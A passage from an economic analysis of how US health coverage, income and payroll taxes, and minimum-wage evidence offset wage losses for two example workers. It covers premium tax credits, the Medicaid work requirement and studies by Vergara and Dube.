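| 200–250% | 2–4% | 6.60–8.44% |
| 250–300% | 4–6% | 8.44–9.96% |
| 300–400% | 6–8.5% | 9.96% |
| Above 400% | 8.5% | no credit |

Between the two limits, the credit responds fairly smoothly to a pay cut. If A lived in Texas and bought a marketplace plan for herself, her required payment would fall from about $1,360 a year to about $960. The extra $400 of credit would offset 12 percent of her lost pay. (The credit for 2026 uses the 2025 poverty line, $21,150 for two people and $15,650 for one.)

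Losing her job in Texas would have the opposite effect. Her $8,000 of unemployment insurance would be too little income to qualify for the premium credit but, while it lasted, too much for Medicaid. With a benchmark premium of $7,200 a year, she would lose a credit of about $5,840 and gain six months of Medicaid worth $3,500 once her unemployment insurance ran out. Public spending on her health insurance would fall by about $2,300, so her medical offset would be about −7 percent.

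People with incomes above 400 percent of the poverty line can't get the premium tax credit. In 2026 the limit for a single person is $62,600, so a worker earning $65,000 gets no credit. If a pay cut takes her to $58,500, she has to pay $5,827 towards the benchmark plan, and the credit covers the rest. If she is 60 and the plan costs $15,000, the credit is $9,173, which is more than the $6,500 she lost in wages. For a younger colleague with the same pay cut and a $7,200 plan, the credit is $1,373, or 21 percent of the loss.

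KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) reports that people with incomes between 400 and 500 percent of the poverty line, just above this cliff, made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but 27 percent of the decline in 2026. KFF expects average paid-up enrolment to fall from 22.3 million to about 17.5 million.

The credit also depends on income over the whole year, which makes it poor insurance against a short layoff. Suppose Worker B is out of work from January to May 2026 and then returns to her old salary. She could take monthly credits while unemployed, but her income for the year would be about $65,000, above the limit. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Technical Analysis of IRS Fact Sheet 2025-10* (2025) explains that Congress removed the cap on repayments starting in 2026, so she would have to repay the excess credit in full. Medicaid has no such yearly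 settlement, so a low-paid worker who correctly reports her income does not have to repay several months' coverage after she finds a job.

### Insurance that came with the job

About half of Americans have health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. Workers usually keep that insurance after a pay cut but lose it after a layoff, although most can stay on the plan for up to 18 months if they pay the entire premium themselves.

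*The Health Wedge and Labor Market Inequality* (Finkelstein, McQuillan and colleagues, 2023) puts the average premium for employer insurance at about $12,000 in 2019, which was 25 percent of average pay for a full-time worker without a degree and 12 percent for a graduate. A low-skill worker who loses employer insurance therefore loses more relative to her pay. But low-paid jobs are less likely to include insurance, so graduates are more likely to lose coverage when they are laid off.

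Because the premium doesn't fall with pay, it also makes low-skill workers more expensive to employ relative to graduates. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that if a payroll tax had paid for the same insurance in 2019, nearly 500,000 more people without degrees would have had jobs. Their model assumes that firms would not have started or stopped offering insurance, so the figure is only a rough guide.

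Employers' contributions to health plans are exempt from income and payroll tax. Swagel and colleagues estimate that subsidizing employer coverage will cost the federal government $7.2 trillion over 2026–2036, not far below the $8.4 trillion for Medicaid and children's coverage. The exemption is worth more to workers in higher tax brackets. If an employer paid an $8,000 plan contribution as wages instead, B would owe another $1,760 in federal income tax and A another $800.

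The exemption also means that a worker who loses this contribution gets no tax relief, because she paid no tax on it. If B had received the $8,000 as taxable wages, her tax bill would have fallen by $1,760 when the job ended.

### Medicare after a disability

Workers who have received Social Security disability insurance for 24 months qualify for Medicare before they turn 65. Cash payments start after a five-month wait, so the total wait for Medicare is usually 29 months. A wage shock that pushes people onto disability insurance therefore adds nothing to Medicare spending for more than two years, but can then raise it for decades.

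Medicare has no income limit, so A and B would both eventually qualify if they became disabled. Until then, A's disability payment of about $1,600 a month would be low enough for Medicaid in an expansion state. B's payment of $3,150 would be too high, and she would have to spend about 8 percent of her income on a benchmark marketplace plan.

### The work requirement

From 1 January 2027, adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify for Medicaid through the expansion must meet a work requirement under the 2025 budget law. The requirement applies in 43 states and the District of Columbia, including three states that have only partly extended coverage. Enrollees can meet it by spending 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, or by having an income of at least $580 a month. Parents of children aged 13 or under are exempt, as are people who are pregnant,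 disabled or medically frail. These rules are described in *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid.

States must check compliance when someone applies and at each renewal, and expansion adults must now renew every six months instead of once a year. A person who cannot prove compliance has 30 days to respond before the state may deny or end coverage. The law also bars people who fail the requirement from marketplace premium credits, so they cannot replace Medicaid with a subsidized marketplace plan.

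Enforcement of the work requirement may start later than January. On 13 November 2026, CMS offered states a grace period until 30 June 2027, during which they check compliance but don't remove people who fail to comply. States have until 11 December to say whether they will use it. By late November about a dozen had said they would, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December without a grace period, according to *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (ABC News, 2026). What people do during this period can still count against them later. In North Carolina, for example, a renewal in July will depend on what the enrollee did from January to June (Salcedo, *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1*, 2026).

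The courts and Congress could still change the rule. On 29 October a federal judge struck down CMS's demand that medically frail people also prove their condition limits their ability to work. Salcedo also reports that 19 states and the District of Columbia have asked for a delay that could last until the end of 2028, and that four other states are suing for the right to decline the requirement. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement.

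#### Who loses coverage after a layoff

The work requirement can make the medical offset negative. For example, a single worker without children who earns $18,000 and is already on Medicaid can now lose her coverage if she loses her job, which would not have happened under the old rules. If she goes a full year without coverage, public spending on her falls by $7,000, an offset of −39 percent of her lost wages.

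She would probably not lose Medicaid immediately. States may accept one month of work between renewals, so if she lost her job in March, her January hours could still qualify her at a June renewal. She would then need another qualifying month before the December renewal. CMS's fact sheet describes the $580 test once as earnings and once as monthly income. If the test counts unemployment insurance as income, she could pass it for longer. Either way, the requirement does the most harm to people who stay out of work after their other support has ended.

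A is exempt from the work requirement because her child is eight. If the child were 14, she would have to meet it. B would usually have to meet it because she has no children, but she could use an exemption for members of households that receive SNAP and are subject to SNAP's own work rules. If she applied for Medicaid during her three months of food aid, she could enroll without working and might keep her coverage until the next renewal. She could not use this exemption if she applied after the food aid stopped.

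States can also exempt people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or 1.5 times the national average. This threshold is easier to meet than the new SNAP waiver test. A state could exempt residents of a manufacturing county with 9 percent unemployment from the Medicaid requirement, but not from SNAP's time limit.

People can also lose coverage without losing work. More than 18,000 people lost Medicaid after Arkansas introduced a work requirement in 2018, according to BenefitsPRO's *Federal judge rules against Medicaid work requirements in Arkansas, Kentucky* (2019). Georgetown CCF's *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) attributes losses under earlier state requirements partly to confusion about reporting. The Arkansas total doesn't show how many people were out of work, so it can't be used to estimate how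 much coverage falls after a layoff.

#### Official estimates

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the requirement to add 5.3 million people to the uninsured in 2034, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025). The law's health provisions together add 10 million, including 700,000 from six-month renewals. CBO had separately estimated that the end of the enhanced premium credits would leave another 4.2 million people uninsured by 2034.

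The work requirement saves the federal government $325.6 billion over ten years, according to CBO figures reported by AONL (2025), an association of nurse leaders. Swagel and colleagues more recently projected that expansion enrolment will fall from 17 million in 2026 to 10 million in 2036, mainly because of the 2025 law.

These estimates use an ordinary economic forecast. In a wave of layoffs, more people would need Medicaid, and fewer of them could show 80 hours of work a month. The work requirement would then probably block more of Medicaid's automatic response than estimated.

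### What the coverage is worth

Medicaid can cost the government $7,000 for a person who would never pay that much for it. *The Value of Medicaid* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, 2019) tries to measure this difference by estimating how much other spending a recipient would give up to keep the coverage. It uses a 2008 lottery in Oregon, which had too few Medicaid places for all the low-income uninsured adults who wanted one and so drew names to decide who could apply. Because the draw was random, the study could treat later differences between winners and losers as effects of the coverage.

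About 60 cents of each Medicaid dollar in effect went to hospitals and others who had been bearing the cost of care that uninsured people didn't pay for. The other 40 cents was the net cost of covering the recipient. Recipients valued their coverage at 50 cents to $1.20 per dollar of net cost, or 20 to 48 cents per dollar of government spending.

The range is wide because the estimates depend on how much people value protection from large, rare medical bills. One can also reasonably object to using willingness to pay at all, because a person with almost no income cannot give up much for insurance, however badly she needs it. A low figure therefore partly reflects her poverty.

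Government cost is the better measure of the effect on the public budget, though it overstates the net burden where public hospitals or local governments were already covering patients' unpaid bills. The recipient's own valuation is more useful for measuring the household's loss. Someone like B might value coverage more than the Oregon recipients did, because she probably has savings that a hospital bill could wipe out.

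### The medical line for workers A and B

The calculation uses 2026 rules in a state that expanded Medicaid and assumes that both workers enrol as soon as they qualify. The benchmark marketplace plan costs $7,200 a year, and A's child has public coverage throughout. A's result depends on where she got her own insurance, so the table shows her with a marketplace plan and with an employer plan. B has an employer plan.

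If A has a marketplace plan, moving her to Medicaid adds $7,000 to public spending but ends her $5,843 premium credit, a net increase of $1,157. She also stops paying $1,357 a year in premiums, which is what the change is worth to her if she considers the two kinds of coverage equally good. If she has an employer plan, she is assumed to keep it after the pay cut and move to Medicaid after a layoff.

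B's unemployment insurance of $2,600 a month is too high for Medicaid, so she spends the first six months on a marketplace plan. Her income for the year, $15,600, is almost exactly the poverty line, and the calculation treats her as just qualifying for the premium tax credit. She pays about $27 a month and the credit covers the other $573, or $3,436 over six months. She then moves to Medicaid, which costs $3,500 for the rest of the year.

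| | Change in public cost | Offset at government cost | Offset at value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pay cut, marketplace plan | +$1,157 | 36% | 42% |
| A, pay cut, employer plan | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| A, no work, marketplace plan | +$1,157 | 4% | 4% |
| A, no work, employer plan | +$7,000 | 22% | 4–11% |
| B, pay cut, employer plan | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| B, no work, employer plan | +$6,936 | 8% | 2–4% |

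The ranges in the last column use the Oregon values for all the new coverage, although those values fit B's marketplace plan less well.

The national accounts don't count premium credits as medical benefits, so using the medical account alone would overstate the extra public spending from A's move off the marketplace about sixfold.

If the loss from a layoff also includes an $8,000 employer contribution, A's offset at government cost falls from 22 to 18 percent and B's from 8 to 7 percent.

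A's results stay the same once states enforce the work requirement, because of her child's age. B could be refused Medicaid when her unemployment insurance ends. If that happened, she would have only her six months of premium credits, and her medical offset would fall from 8 to 4 percent.

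## Federal income taxes: why high earners' losses fall on the Treasury

Worker B qualifies for few benefits, but she pays $10,970 a year in federal income tax, and she pays less when her wages fall. Worker A owes no federal income tax after claiming her child credit, so the tax absorbs part of B's loss but none of A's.

### Marginal and average rates

The federal income tax applies a different rate to each slice, or bracket, of income. Workers first subtract a standard deduction. For 2026 it is $16,100 for a single person, $24,150 for most single parents and $32,200 for a married couple, according to IRS (2025). The brackets apply to what is left:

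| Rate | Taxable income above, single | Taxable income above, married couple | Wage at which a single worker reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $16,100 |
| 12% | $12,400 | $24,800 | $28,500 |
| 22% | $50,400 | $100,800 | $66,500 |
| 24% | $105,700 | $211,400 | $121,800 |
| 32% | $201,775 | $403,550 | $217,875 |
| 35% | $256,225 | $512,450 | $272,325 |
| 37% | $640,600 | $768,700 | $656,700 |

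B has $73,900 of taxable income. She pays 10 percent on the first $12,400, 12 percent on the next $38,000 and 22 percent on the remaining $23,500, which comes to $10,970. Her *marginal rate*, the rate on her last dollar, is 22 percent. Her *average rate*, her total tax divided by her total income, is 12.2 percent.

A pay cut comes off the top of her income, so the marginal rate determines how much of it the Treasury absorbs. If she loses her whole salary, she also loses the slices taxed at 10 and 12 percent and the $16,100 on which she paid nothing. The average rate then determines the offset:

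- **small pay cut: offset ≈ T′(w₀)**, the marginal rate
- **total loss of income: offset = T(w₀) ÷ w₀**, the average rate

The marginal rate is higher than the average rate for workers with incomes like B's, so the Treasury loses more from pay cuts than from layoffs that remove the same amount of pay. If a hundred workers like B each take a 10 percent pay cut, they lose $900,000 in wages and the Treasury loses $198,000. If ten of them go a year without work instead, the lost wages are the same but the Treasury loses only $109,700.

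When a pay cut crosses a bracket threshold, the share of the loss offset by lower taxes is between the two brackets' rates. If a single worker's pay drops from $70,000 to $63,000, she loses $3,500 from the 22 percent bracket and $3,500 from the 12 percent bracket, so her tax falls by 17 percent of the loss.

The average tax rate gives the share of lost pay offset by lower income tax only if the worker has little other income that year. Suppose B loses her job on 1 July, collects unemployment insurance for six months and returns to her old salary a year later. She has wages in both tax years, so most of her lost pay would have been taxed in her higher brackets. Under 2026 rules, her income tax falls by $13,628 over the two years, or 15 percent of the lost pay, even though she owes $1,872 on her unemployment insurance. If B had a husband who also earned $90,000, a full calendar year without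 work would reduce the couple's tax by the same 15 percent of her lost pay, because their brackets are twice as wide.

Income tax thresholds rise each year with inflation but not with economic growth (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). So when a worker's pay stays flat while prices rise, the Treasury also absorbs part of that real pay cut.

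### Payroll and state taxes

Gross federal income tax does not include payroll tax, the largest tax most low-paid workers pay. Employees pay 7.65 percent of their wages in payroll tax, 6.2 percent for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare, according to EconoFact, an economics publication based at Tufts University. The tax has no standard deduction, so A pays it on all of her $32,000, which comes to $2,448.

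The Social Security part of the payroll tax applies only to earnings up to $184,500, so the federal share of a pay cut varies among high earners. A single worker earning $150,000 pays 24 percent income tax and 7.65 percent payroll tax on her last dollar, or 31.65 percent. Someone earning $190,000 pays 25.45 percent, less than B's 29.65 percent.

Employers pay another 7.65 percent. If A loses her job, the government loses $2,448 from her employer and $2,448 from her, but only her own share offsets part of her household's loss. The government therefore loses more than the offset rate implies. It may recover some of this decades later, because a worker who pays into Social Security on lower earnings can end up with a smaller pension.

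State income taxes vary too much for one example to represent them. Texas and Florida don't tax wages, while a flat 4 percent state tax with no deductions would offset another 4 percent of the lost pay for both A and B. This offset may not last, because states have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, as Dynan and colleagues note. A state that loses revenue in a downturn may have to cut spending or raise other taxes.

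### Who pays

Households paid an average of 20.6 percent of their income in federal taxes in 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Watson and Kraschel, in *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022*, break down the agency's rates by type of tax:

| Average rate, 2022 | Lowest-income fifth | Highest-income fifth |
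|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | −10.1% | 16.6% |
| Payroll taxes | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| Corporate income tax | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| All federal taxes, including excise | 1.4% | about 26% |

(The figure of about 26 percent comes from adding up the components. Watson and Kraschel give 23.2 percent, but the three taxes above already total 25.6 percent.)

The individual income tax accounts for nearly all of the difference in average federal tax rates between rich and poor, and payroll taxes partly offset that difference. These rates can't be applied directly to a lost wage because the Congressional Budget Office divides taxes by a broad measure of income that includes employer health contributions and Medicare benefits. The highest-income fifth also has substantial capital gains and business profits.

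The top half of taxpayers paid nearly 97 percent of the $2.14 trillion in federal income tax for 2023, and the top 1 percent paid 38.4 percent, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favours lower taxes. The group's figures for 2022 show an average income tax rate of 3.7 percent for the bottom half and 26.1 percent for the top 1 percent. But the 38.4 percent share overstates how much revenue depends on high salaries, because the richest taxpayers get much of their income from investments and businesses. A shock that cut salaries and raised profits could leave the tax paid on that income unchanged or even increase it.

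Tax returns don't record education, so the split between graduates and everyone else has to come from surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Highest education level of any member*, a table from its 2020 survey of household spending, divides households by whether anyone in them has a bachelor's degree:

| Share of national total, 2020 | No graduate | At least one graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 53.3% | 46.7% |
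| Wages and salaries | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| Federal income taxes | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| State and local income taxes | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| Public assistance, SSI and SNAP | 81.3% | 18.7% |

Households with a college graduate paid 13 percent of their pre-tax income in federal income tax, while other households paid 5 percent. Households in which someone had a postgraduate degree made up a fifth of all households but paid nearly half of the tax.

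The survey is the nearest available match to the two skill groups, but it is not exact. An electrician without a degree who is married to a teacher counts as part of a graduate household. The survey also seems to subtract refundable credits, since households where nobody finished high school have a slightly negative share of the tax. If so, graduates' share of income tax before those credits would be somewhat below 83 percent. The data are also from 2020, a pandemic year, although the table lists stimulus payments separately.

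The last row partly supports Vergara's assumption that all income maintenance benefits go to low-skill workers. About four-fifths of the benefits from the programmes in that row do, but the row excludes the tax credits.

The gap between the groups is much narrower for taxes as a whole. *Education Pays 2026* (Pender, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the taxes that full-time workers with median earnings paid in 2024, including payroll, state, sales and property taxes. A high school graduate on $50,600 paid $11,000, or 22 percent, and someone with a bachelor's degree on $81,800 paid $20,000, or 24 percent. The worker with the degree therefore paid $9,000 more tax on $31,200 more pay, or about 29 cents per extra dollar. If her pay fell to the high school median, her taxes might not fall by the full $9,000, because her property tax wouldn't fall with her salary.

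### Why low earners get so little relief

A tax can absorb part of a wage loss in dollars without reducing it in percentage terms. Under a flat 15 percent tax, a worker who loses $1,000 in pay owes $150 less, but her after-tax income still falls by the same percentage as her pay. The tax reduces her percentage loss only if her average tax rate falls with her income.

Low earners rarely fell into a lower tax bracket when they lost pay in the recessions of the late twentieth century, as Winship explains in *The effect of taxes and transfers on low-earning workers' income* (2024), written for the Economic Innovation Group. Nearly all of the bottom fifth of earners were already in the lowest bracket. In 2001 Congress created a 10 percent bracket below the existing 15 percent one, which gave some of them a little relief. In 2017 it cut the 15 percent rate to 12 percent, which lowered low earners'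 taxes but also reduced what they gained from dropping into the 10 percent bracket.

Refundable credits offset more of the loss. Among the bottom fifth of working-age men, pre-tax earnings fell by 19 percent between 2006 and 2009, while earnings after taxes and credits fell by 14 percent. Part of this difference came from Congress expanding the credits in 2009, so the difference overstates the automatic response. Winship also left out anyone with no earnings during the year, who would have lost the credits altogether.

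The national accounts treat these credits as transfers, so they record very little income tax from low earners. In the lowest-income fifth, refundable credits came to 12 percent of income in 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Without them, the group's income tax rate would have been about 2 percent instead of −10 percent. If a wage shock wiped out this group's earnings, gross federal income tax would barely change.

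Low-paid workers still pay substantial federal taxes over time. Pope (2025) followed working-age households through six surveys covering 2008 to 2018 in *Taxes Exceed Welfare Benefits for Most Poor Workers*. Over the whole period, 96 percent of these households paid more in federal income and payroll taxes than they received in unemployment insurance, SNAP, family assistance and refundable credits. In 2010, soon after the recession, the poorest fifth on average received more than they paid. By 2018, even the poorest tenth paid more than they received.

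Pope works for the Manhattan Institute, which campaigns for smaller government. The comparison counts the employer's half of the payroll tax but leaves out Medicaid, housing aid and disability benefits, so it does not fully measure what these households cost the government. It does show that when low-paid workers are laid off, the Treasury loses revenue, mostly payroll tax, and pays more in benefits.

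### The tax line for workers A and B

A's income tax line is zero in both cases because the cash table already includes the $285 rise in her refundable child credit after the pay cut.

All of the $9,000 that B loses in her pay cut would have been taxed at 22 percent. In the calendar year without work, her $15,600 of taxable unemployment insurance is just below her standard deduction, so she owes no income tax. Neither worker pays payroll tax on unemployment insurance.

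| Fall in tax over the year | A, pay cut | A, no work | B, pay cut | B, no work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | $0 | $0 | $1,980 | $10,970 |
| Employee payroll tax | $245 | $2,448 | $689 | $6,885 |
| **Total** | **$245** | **$2,448** | **$2,669** | **$17,855** |
| **Share of lost pay** | **8%** | **8%** | **30%** | **20%** |

When B's pay is cut, only the drop in these taxes offsets her loss, since she gains no cash or medical benefits. When she loses her job, the drop in these taxes is worth slightly more to her than her unemployment insurance and food aid combined.

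Counting only gross federal income tax would miss A's tax loss entirely and capture about three-quarters of B's loss from the pay cut and three-fifths from the year without work.

### A single number for progressivity

Economists often replace the full set of tax and benefit rules with a short formula:

**after-tax income = λ × (pre-tax income)^(1−τ)**

Here "after-tax" income includes transfers. λ sets the general level of taxes, and τ measures how progressive they are. Everyone keeps the same share of their income if τ is 0, and everyone ends up with the same after-tax income if τ is 1. *Welfare Effects of Labor Income Tax Changes on Married Couples* (2021), which writes the formula as a tax function and uses θ in place of τ, describes it as a remarkably good approximation of the US system. Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, who popularized the formula, estimated τ at 0.181 for the United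 States in *Optimal Tax Progressivity* (2017).

With that value, a 1 percent fall in pre-tax income lowers after-tax income by 0.82 percent, and a 10 percent fall lowers it by 8.3 percent. This *pass-through* is the same at every income.

It is easy to read τ as an offset rate of 18 cents per dollar, but τ compares percentages. The formula's offset for a small pay cut is its marginal tax rate:

**marginal rate = τ + (1 − τ) × average rate**

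A household that pays 20 percent of its income in tax, net of benefits, would recover 34 cents of a lost dollar. A household whose taxes equal its benefits would recover 18 cents, and one that receives net benefits worth 10 percent of its income would recover 10 cents. Under this formula, poorer households always recover a smaller share of their losses.

The formula works reasonably well for B. If λ is chosen to match her present after-tax income, it gives an offset of 34 percent on her pay cut, compared with 30 percent under the actual rules. The formula fails badly for A. She now receives about $3,500 more in tax credits and food aid than she pays in payroll tax, so it gives her an offset of only 8 percent. Her actual offset from cash benefits and payroll tax is 69 percent, because her EITC and SNAP both rise steeply as her pay falls.

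The formula smooths over these local differences. *Tax Mechanisms and Gradient Flows* (2019) defines a *local rate of progressivity* at each income y:

**p(y) = y × T″(y) ÷ (1 − T′(y))**

When a worker's income rises by 1 percent, the share she keeps of her next dollar falls by this percentage. In the formula, it equals τ at every income. In a bracketed tax, it is zero inside each bracket, because the marginal rate doesn't change there, and all the progressivity comes at the thresholds. B stays in the same bracket after her pay cut, so her marginal rate stays at 22 percent.

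The formula has a bigger problem with job losses, because it assigns zero income to a household with zero earnings and so leaves out unemployment insurance and any other benefit for people without work. For A's year without work, it implies an offset of −11 percent, since she would lose her credits and food aid along with her wages. Under the actual rules, cash benefits and payroll tax offset 33 percent of her loss.

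## What state minimum-wage increases reveal about offsets

The calculations for workers A and B apply the written rules to people who claim everything they are entitled to. Real workers may claim less, or live with better-paid relatives whose income disqualifies them. State minimum-wage increases let researchers measure how benefits and taxes actually respond when wages change, because the increases happen on known dates and researchers can compare the affected workers with those in similar places that had no increase.

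State minimum-wage increases raise pay, so benefits should fall. If a household gains a dollar in wages and loses 30 cents in benefits, the offset is 30 cents. If benefits respond equally to wage gains and losses, they would also replace 30 cents of a dollar of lost wages.

### Fifty increases and their comparison states

Vergara studied state minimum-wage increases large enough to affect many workers. A state had to raise its minimum wage above the federal level by at least 25 cents an hour in 2016 dollars, and at least 2 percent of its workers had to have earned less than the new minimum. It also had to have had no other such increase in the previous three years. The data cover 1997 to 2019, and Vergara followed each state from three years before an increase to four years after, so the increases had to fall between 2000 and 2015. Fifty increases qualified, in 32 states and the District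 of Columbia.

Vergara compared each increase with states that had no qualifying increase during the same eight years. For California's 2007 increase, these were the states without one from 2004 to 2011. Vergara built a separate dataset for each of the 50 increases and combined them to estimate an average effect, a method called a *stacked event study*. Pooling all states and years would be simpler, but it could compare a state that has just raised its minimum wage with one that did so two years earlier. If benefits were still falling in the earlier state, this comparison would understate the fall in the later one.

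The regression for the average effect is:

**log Y = β × D + state effect + year effect + controls + error**

Y is the logarithm of an outcome such as benefits per working-age person. D is 1 for a state that raised its minimum wage, from the year of the increase onwards, and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes changes that all the compared states shared. The controls account for federal increases and state increases too small to qualify. A β of −0.04 means the outcome fell by about 4 percent.

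Vergara ran this regression in three ways, comparing each state with states anywhere in the country, only with states in the same census region, or only with states in the same one of the nine census divisions. The narrower comparisons protect better against regional shocks. This matters because 26 of the 50 increases came between 2005 and 2009, and the recession that began in late 2007 hit some regions much harder than others.

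### Wages rose and benefits fell

The table gives each outcome's average level and its percentage change after a minimum-wage increase. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in parentheses. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate.

| Outcome | Average level, 2016 dollars | Change, all states compared | Change, same region | Change, same division |
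|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill average wage | $19,397 | +1.7% (0.6) | +1.3% (0.6) | +1.5% (0.5) |
| High-skill average wage | $61,401 | 0.0% (0.7) | −0.3% (0.6) | +0.2% (0.8) |
| Income maintenance benefits | $1,057 | −4.0% (1.5) | −4.9% (1.2) | −5.0% (1.5) |
| Medical benefits | $4,541 | +0.4% (0.9) | +0.1% (0.9) | +0.6% (0.9) |
| Gross federal income taxes | $7,179 | 0.0% (0.9) | −0.6% (0.9) | +0.5% (0.8) |

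The wage rows are averages per labour-force participant, including the unemployed, and the other rows are per working-age person.

The minimum wage rose by about 14 percent in the year of an increase. Low-skill pay rose much less on average because many of these workers already earned more than the new minimum. Nearly all of the gain came from higher hourly pay. Employment, hours and labour-force participation did not change detectably, so these increases show how much taxes and transfers offset a change in pay but provide little evidence on how much they offset the loss of a job.

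The gains were similar for men and women and across levels of schooling below a degree. Teenagers and black workers may have gained somewhat more. The result also holds when the sample includes better-paid workers without degrees, except those at the very top of the wage distribution.

### The implied offset rate

Vergara does not report an offset rate, and the calculation that follows is not in the paper. It needs one more number from the 2022 version, which puts total income maintenance benefits at 14 percent of total low-skill wages. The offset on the wage gain is then:

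**offset = 0.14 × percentage fall in benefits ÷ percentage rise in wages**

- All states compared: 0.14 × 4.0 ÷ 1.7 = **33 cents per dollar**
- Same region: 0.14 × 4.9 ÷ 1.3 = **53 cents**
- Same division: 0.14 × 5.0 ÷ 1.5 = **47 cents**

The average dollar changes in benefits and wages aren't directly comparable, because they cover different groups. A 5 percent fall in benefits is $53 averaged over everyone of working age, including graduates and people outside the labour force, while a 1.7 percent rise in the low-skill wage is $330 for each low-skill participant. Dividing $53 by $330 gives a very different answer, an offset of only 16 cents per dollar.

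The wage gain and the fall in benefits have to be measured over the same people. If benefits of $1,057 per working-age person equal 14 percent of low-skill wages, those wages are about $7,550 per working-age person. A 1.7 percent rise in wages is then $128, not $330. A 4 percent fall in benefits is $42, which is again 33 cents per dollar of added wages.

The range of 33 to 53 cents understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of comparison states. The wage and benefit estimates both have large standard errors. If their errors are unrelated, the 47-cent figure has a 95 percent interval of very roughly 6 to 88 cents. The range also depends directly on the 14 percent ratio, and a ratio of 10 percent would lower it to 24 to 38 cents.

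The upper part of the range seems too high given the benefit rules. A parent who receives SNAP and is in the EITC's phase-out range loses 40 to 57 cents of food aid and credit for each extra dollar she earns. The average offset could be about 50 cents only if nearly all of the wage gains went to parents like her, or if many families also crossed an eligibility cliff. But some of the gains went to teenagers in comfortable families and to workers without children, who had few benefits to lose.

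#### The 2025 version

Vergara revised the paper in February 2025, adding the subtitle *The Role of Firm Profits*. The revision uses the same 50 increases and reports the same average levels and estimated changes in wages, benefits and taxes. It moves the results for high-skill wages, medical benefits and federal income taxes to an appendix.

Vergara's headline *elasticity* of benefits, the percentage change in benefits for each 1 percent rise in the minimum wage, went from between −0.31 and −0.39 in the 2022 version to between −0.35 and −0.45 in the 2025 version. The estimated fall in benefits is the same, but Vergara now divides it by the average minimum-wage increase over the whole period after the event, about 12 percent, instead of the first-year increase. The elasticity of wages rises in the same proportion, so the implied offset remains 33 to 53 cents.

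The revision also gives more attention to the employers who paid for the raises. Profits per establishment in restaurants, hotels, shops and low-skill health services fell by about 6 percent, compared with just under 5 percent in the 2022 estimate. Lower profits reduce corporate tax revenue, which roughly cancels the government's savings on benefits. The net effect on the budget was a small gain in the 2022 version, under most assumptions about the corporate tax rate, but is a small loss in the 2025 version. Vergara now describes the estimate of savings on workers' benefits as "a coarse approximation".

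### Why taxes and medical benefits seemed not to move

The estimates in the table are far too imprecise to show that a change in low-skill pay has no effect on income tax. The standard error for taxes is 0.9 percent of $7,179, or about $65 per working-age person, so the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of $127 to a rise of $127. The entire wage gain was only about $128 per working-age person, so even if all of it had gone to income tax, the rise in revenue would have been barely detectable.

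The estimate is too imprecise to detect a normal tax response. If the Treasury took 12 cents of each extra dollar, revenue would rise by about $15 per working-age person, or 0.2 percent of the account. Detecting that change would require an estimate about eight times as precise. The actual response was probably even smaller, because many low-paid parents owe no income tax and the account omits payroll tax.

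Some of the noise comes from changes in graduates' pay that have nothing to do with the minimum wage. If graduates' average pay in a state rose by 1 percent, or $614, a 22 percent tax rate would add $135 to each graduate's tax bill. A low-skill worker who gained $330 and paid 12 percent would owe only about $40 more, so a small change in graduates' pay could hide the whole effect on low-skill workers' taxes.

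The medical estimate is also imprecise. In the comparison with all states, the interval runs from a fall of $62 per working-age person to a rise of $98. A $62 fall would equal 48 cents per dollar of wage gain, so the data are consistent with anything from large Medicaid savings to none. The account also includes Medicare spending, which makes a Medicaid response harder to detect.

The medical result is also a weak guide to the present system because the four-year follow-up for 31 of the 50 increases ended before 2014, when states began expanding Medicaid. Before then, many low-paid adults had no public coverage to lose when their pay rose.

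### What other studies of minimum wages found

Two other studies measure the benefits that families lost when minimum wages rose. Both find an offset, and together they suggest it is towards the lower end of the range implied by Vergara's estimates.

#### Family incomes

*Minimum Wages and the Distribution of Family Incomes* (Dube 2018) uses survey data on Americans under 65 from 1984 to 2013 to estimate how a higher minimum wage changes the share of people below each income level. It then converts these changes into income gains at each point in the distribution. The main estimates measure the effect three or more years after an increase.

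Dube repeated the analysis with a broader measure of income that adds refundable tax credits, food aid, housing aid and school lunches to cash income. Across the bottom 30 percent of the income distribution, gains on this measure were on average 66 percent as large as gains in cash income. Families therefore lost about 34 cents in credits and non-cash benefits for each dollar of cash income they gained, about two-thirds of it in tax credits. The 66 percent figure is from the version published in 2019. Dube's estimate in a 2017 draft was 72 percent, which implies a loss of 28 cents.

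The offset was about 40 percent at the 15th percentile of family income, just above the poverty line, where many families become ineligible for SNAP, but only about 15 percent at the 10th and 20th percentiles. For example, Dube predicted that raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $12 would increase cash income at the 10th percentile by $2,140 a year, or by $1,826 after the loss of credits and benefits.

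These figures describe positions in the income distribution and may not apply to particular families. A different family may be at the 15th percentile after an increase, and adding benefits to income can also change the ranking. Dube found that the two income measures rank families in the bottom half almost identically, but this doesn't show whether a minimum-wage increase reorders them.

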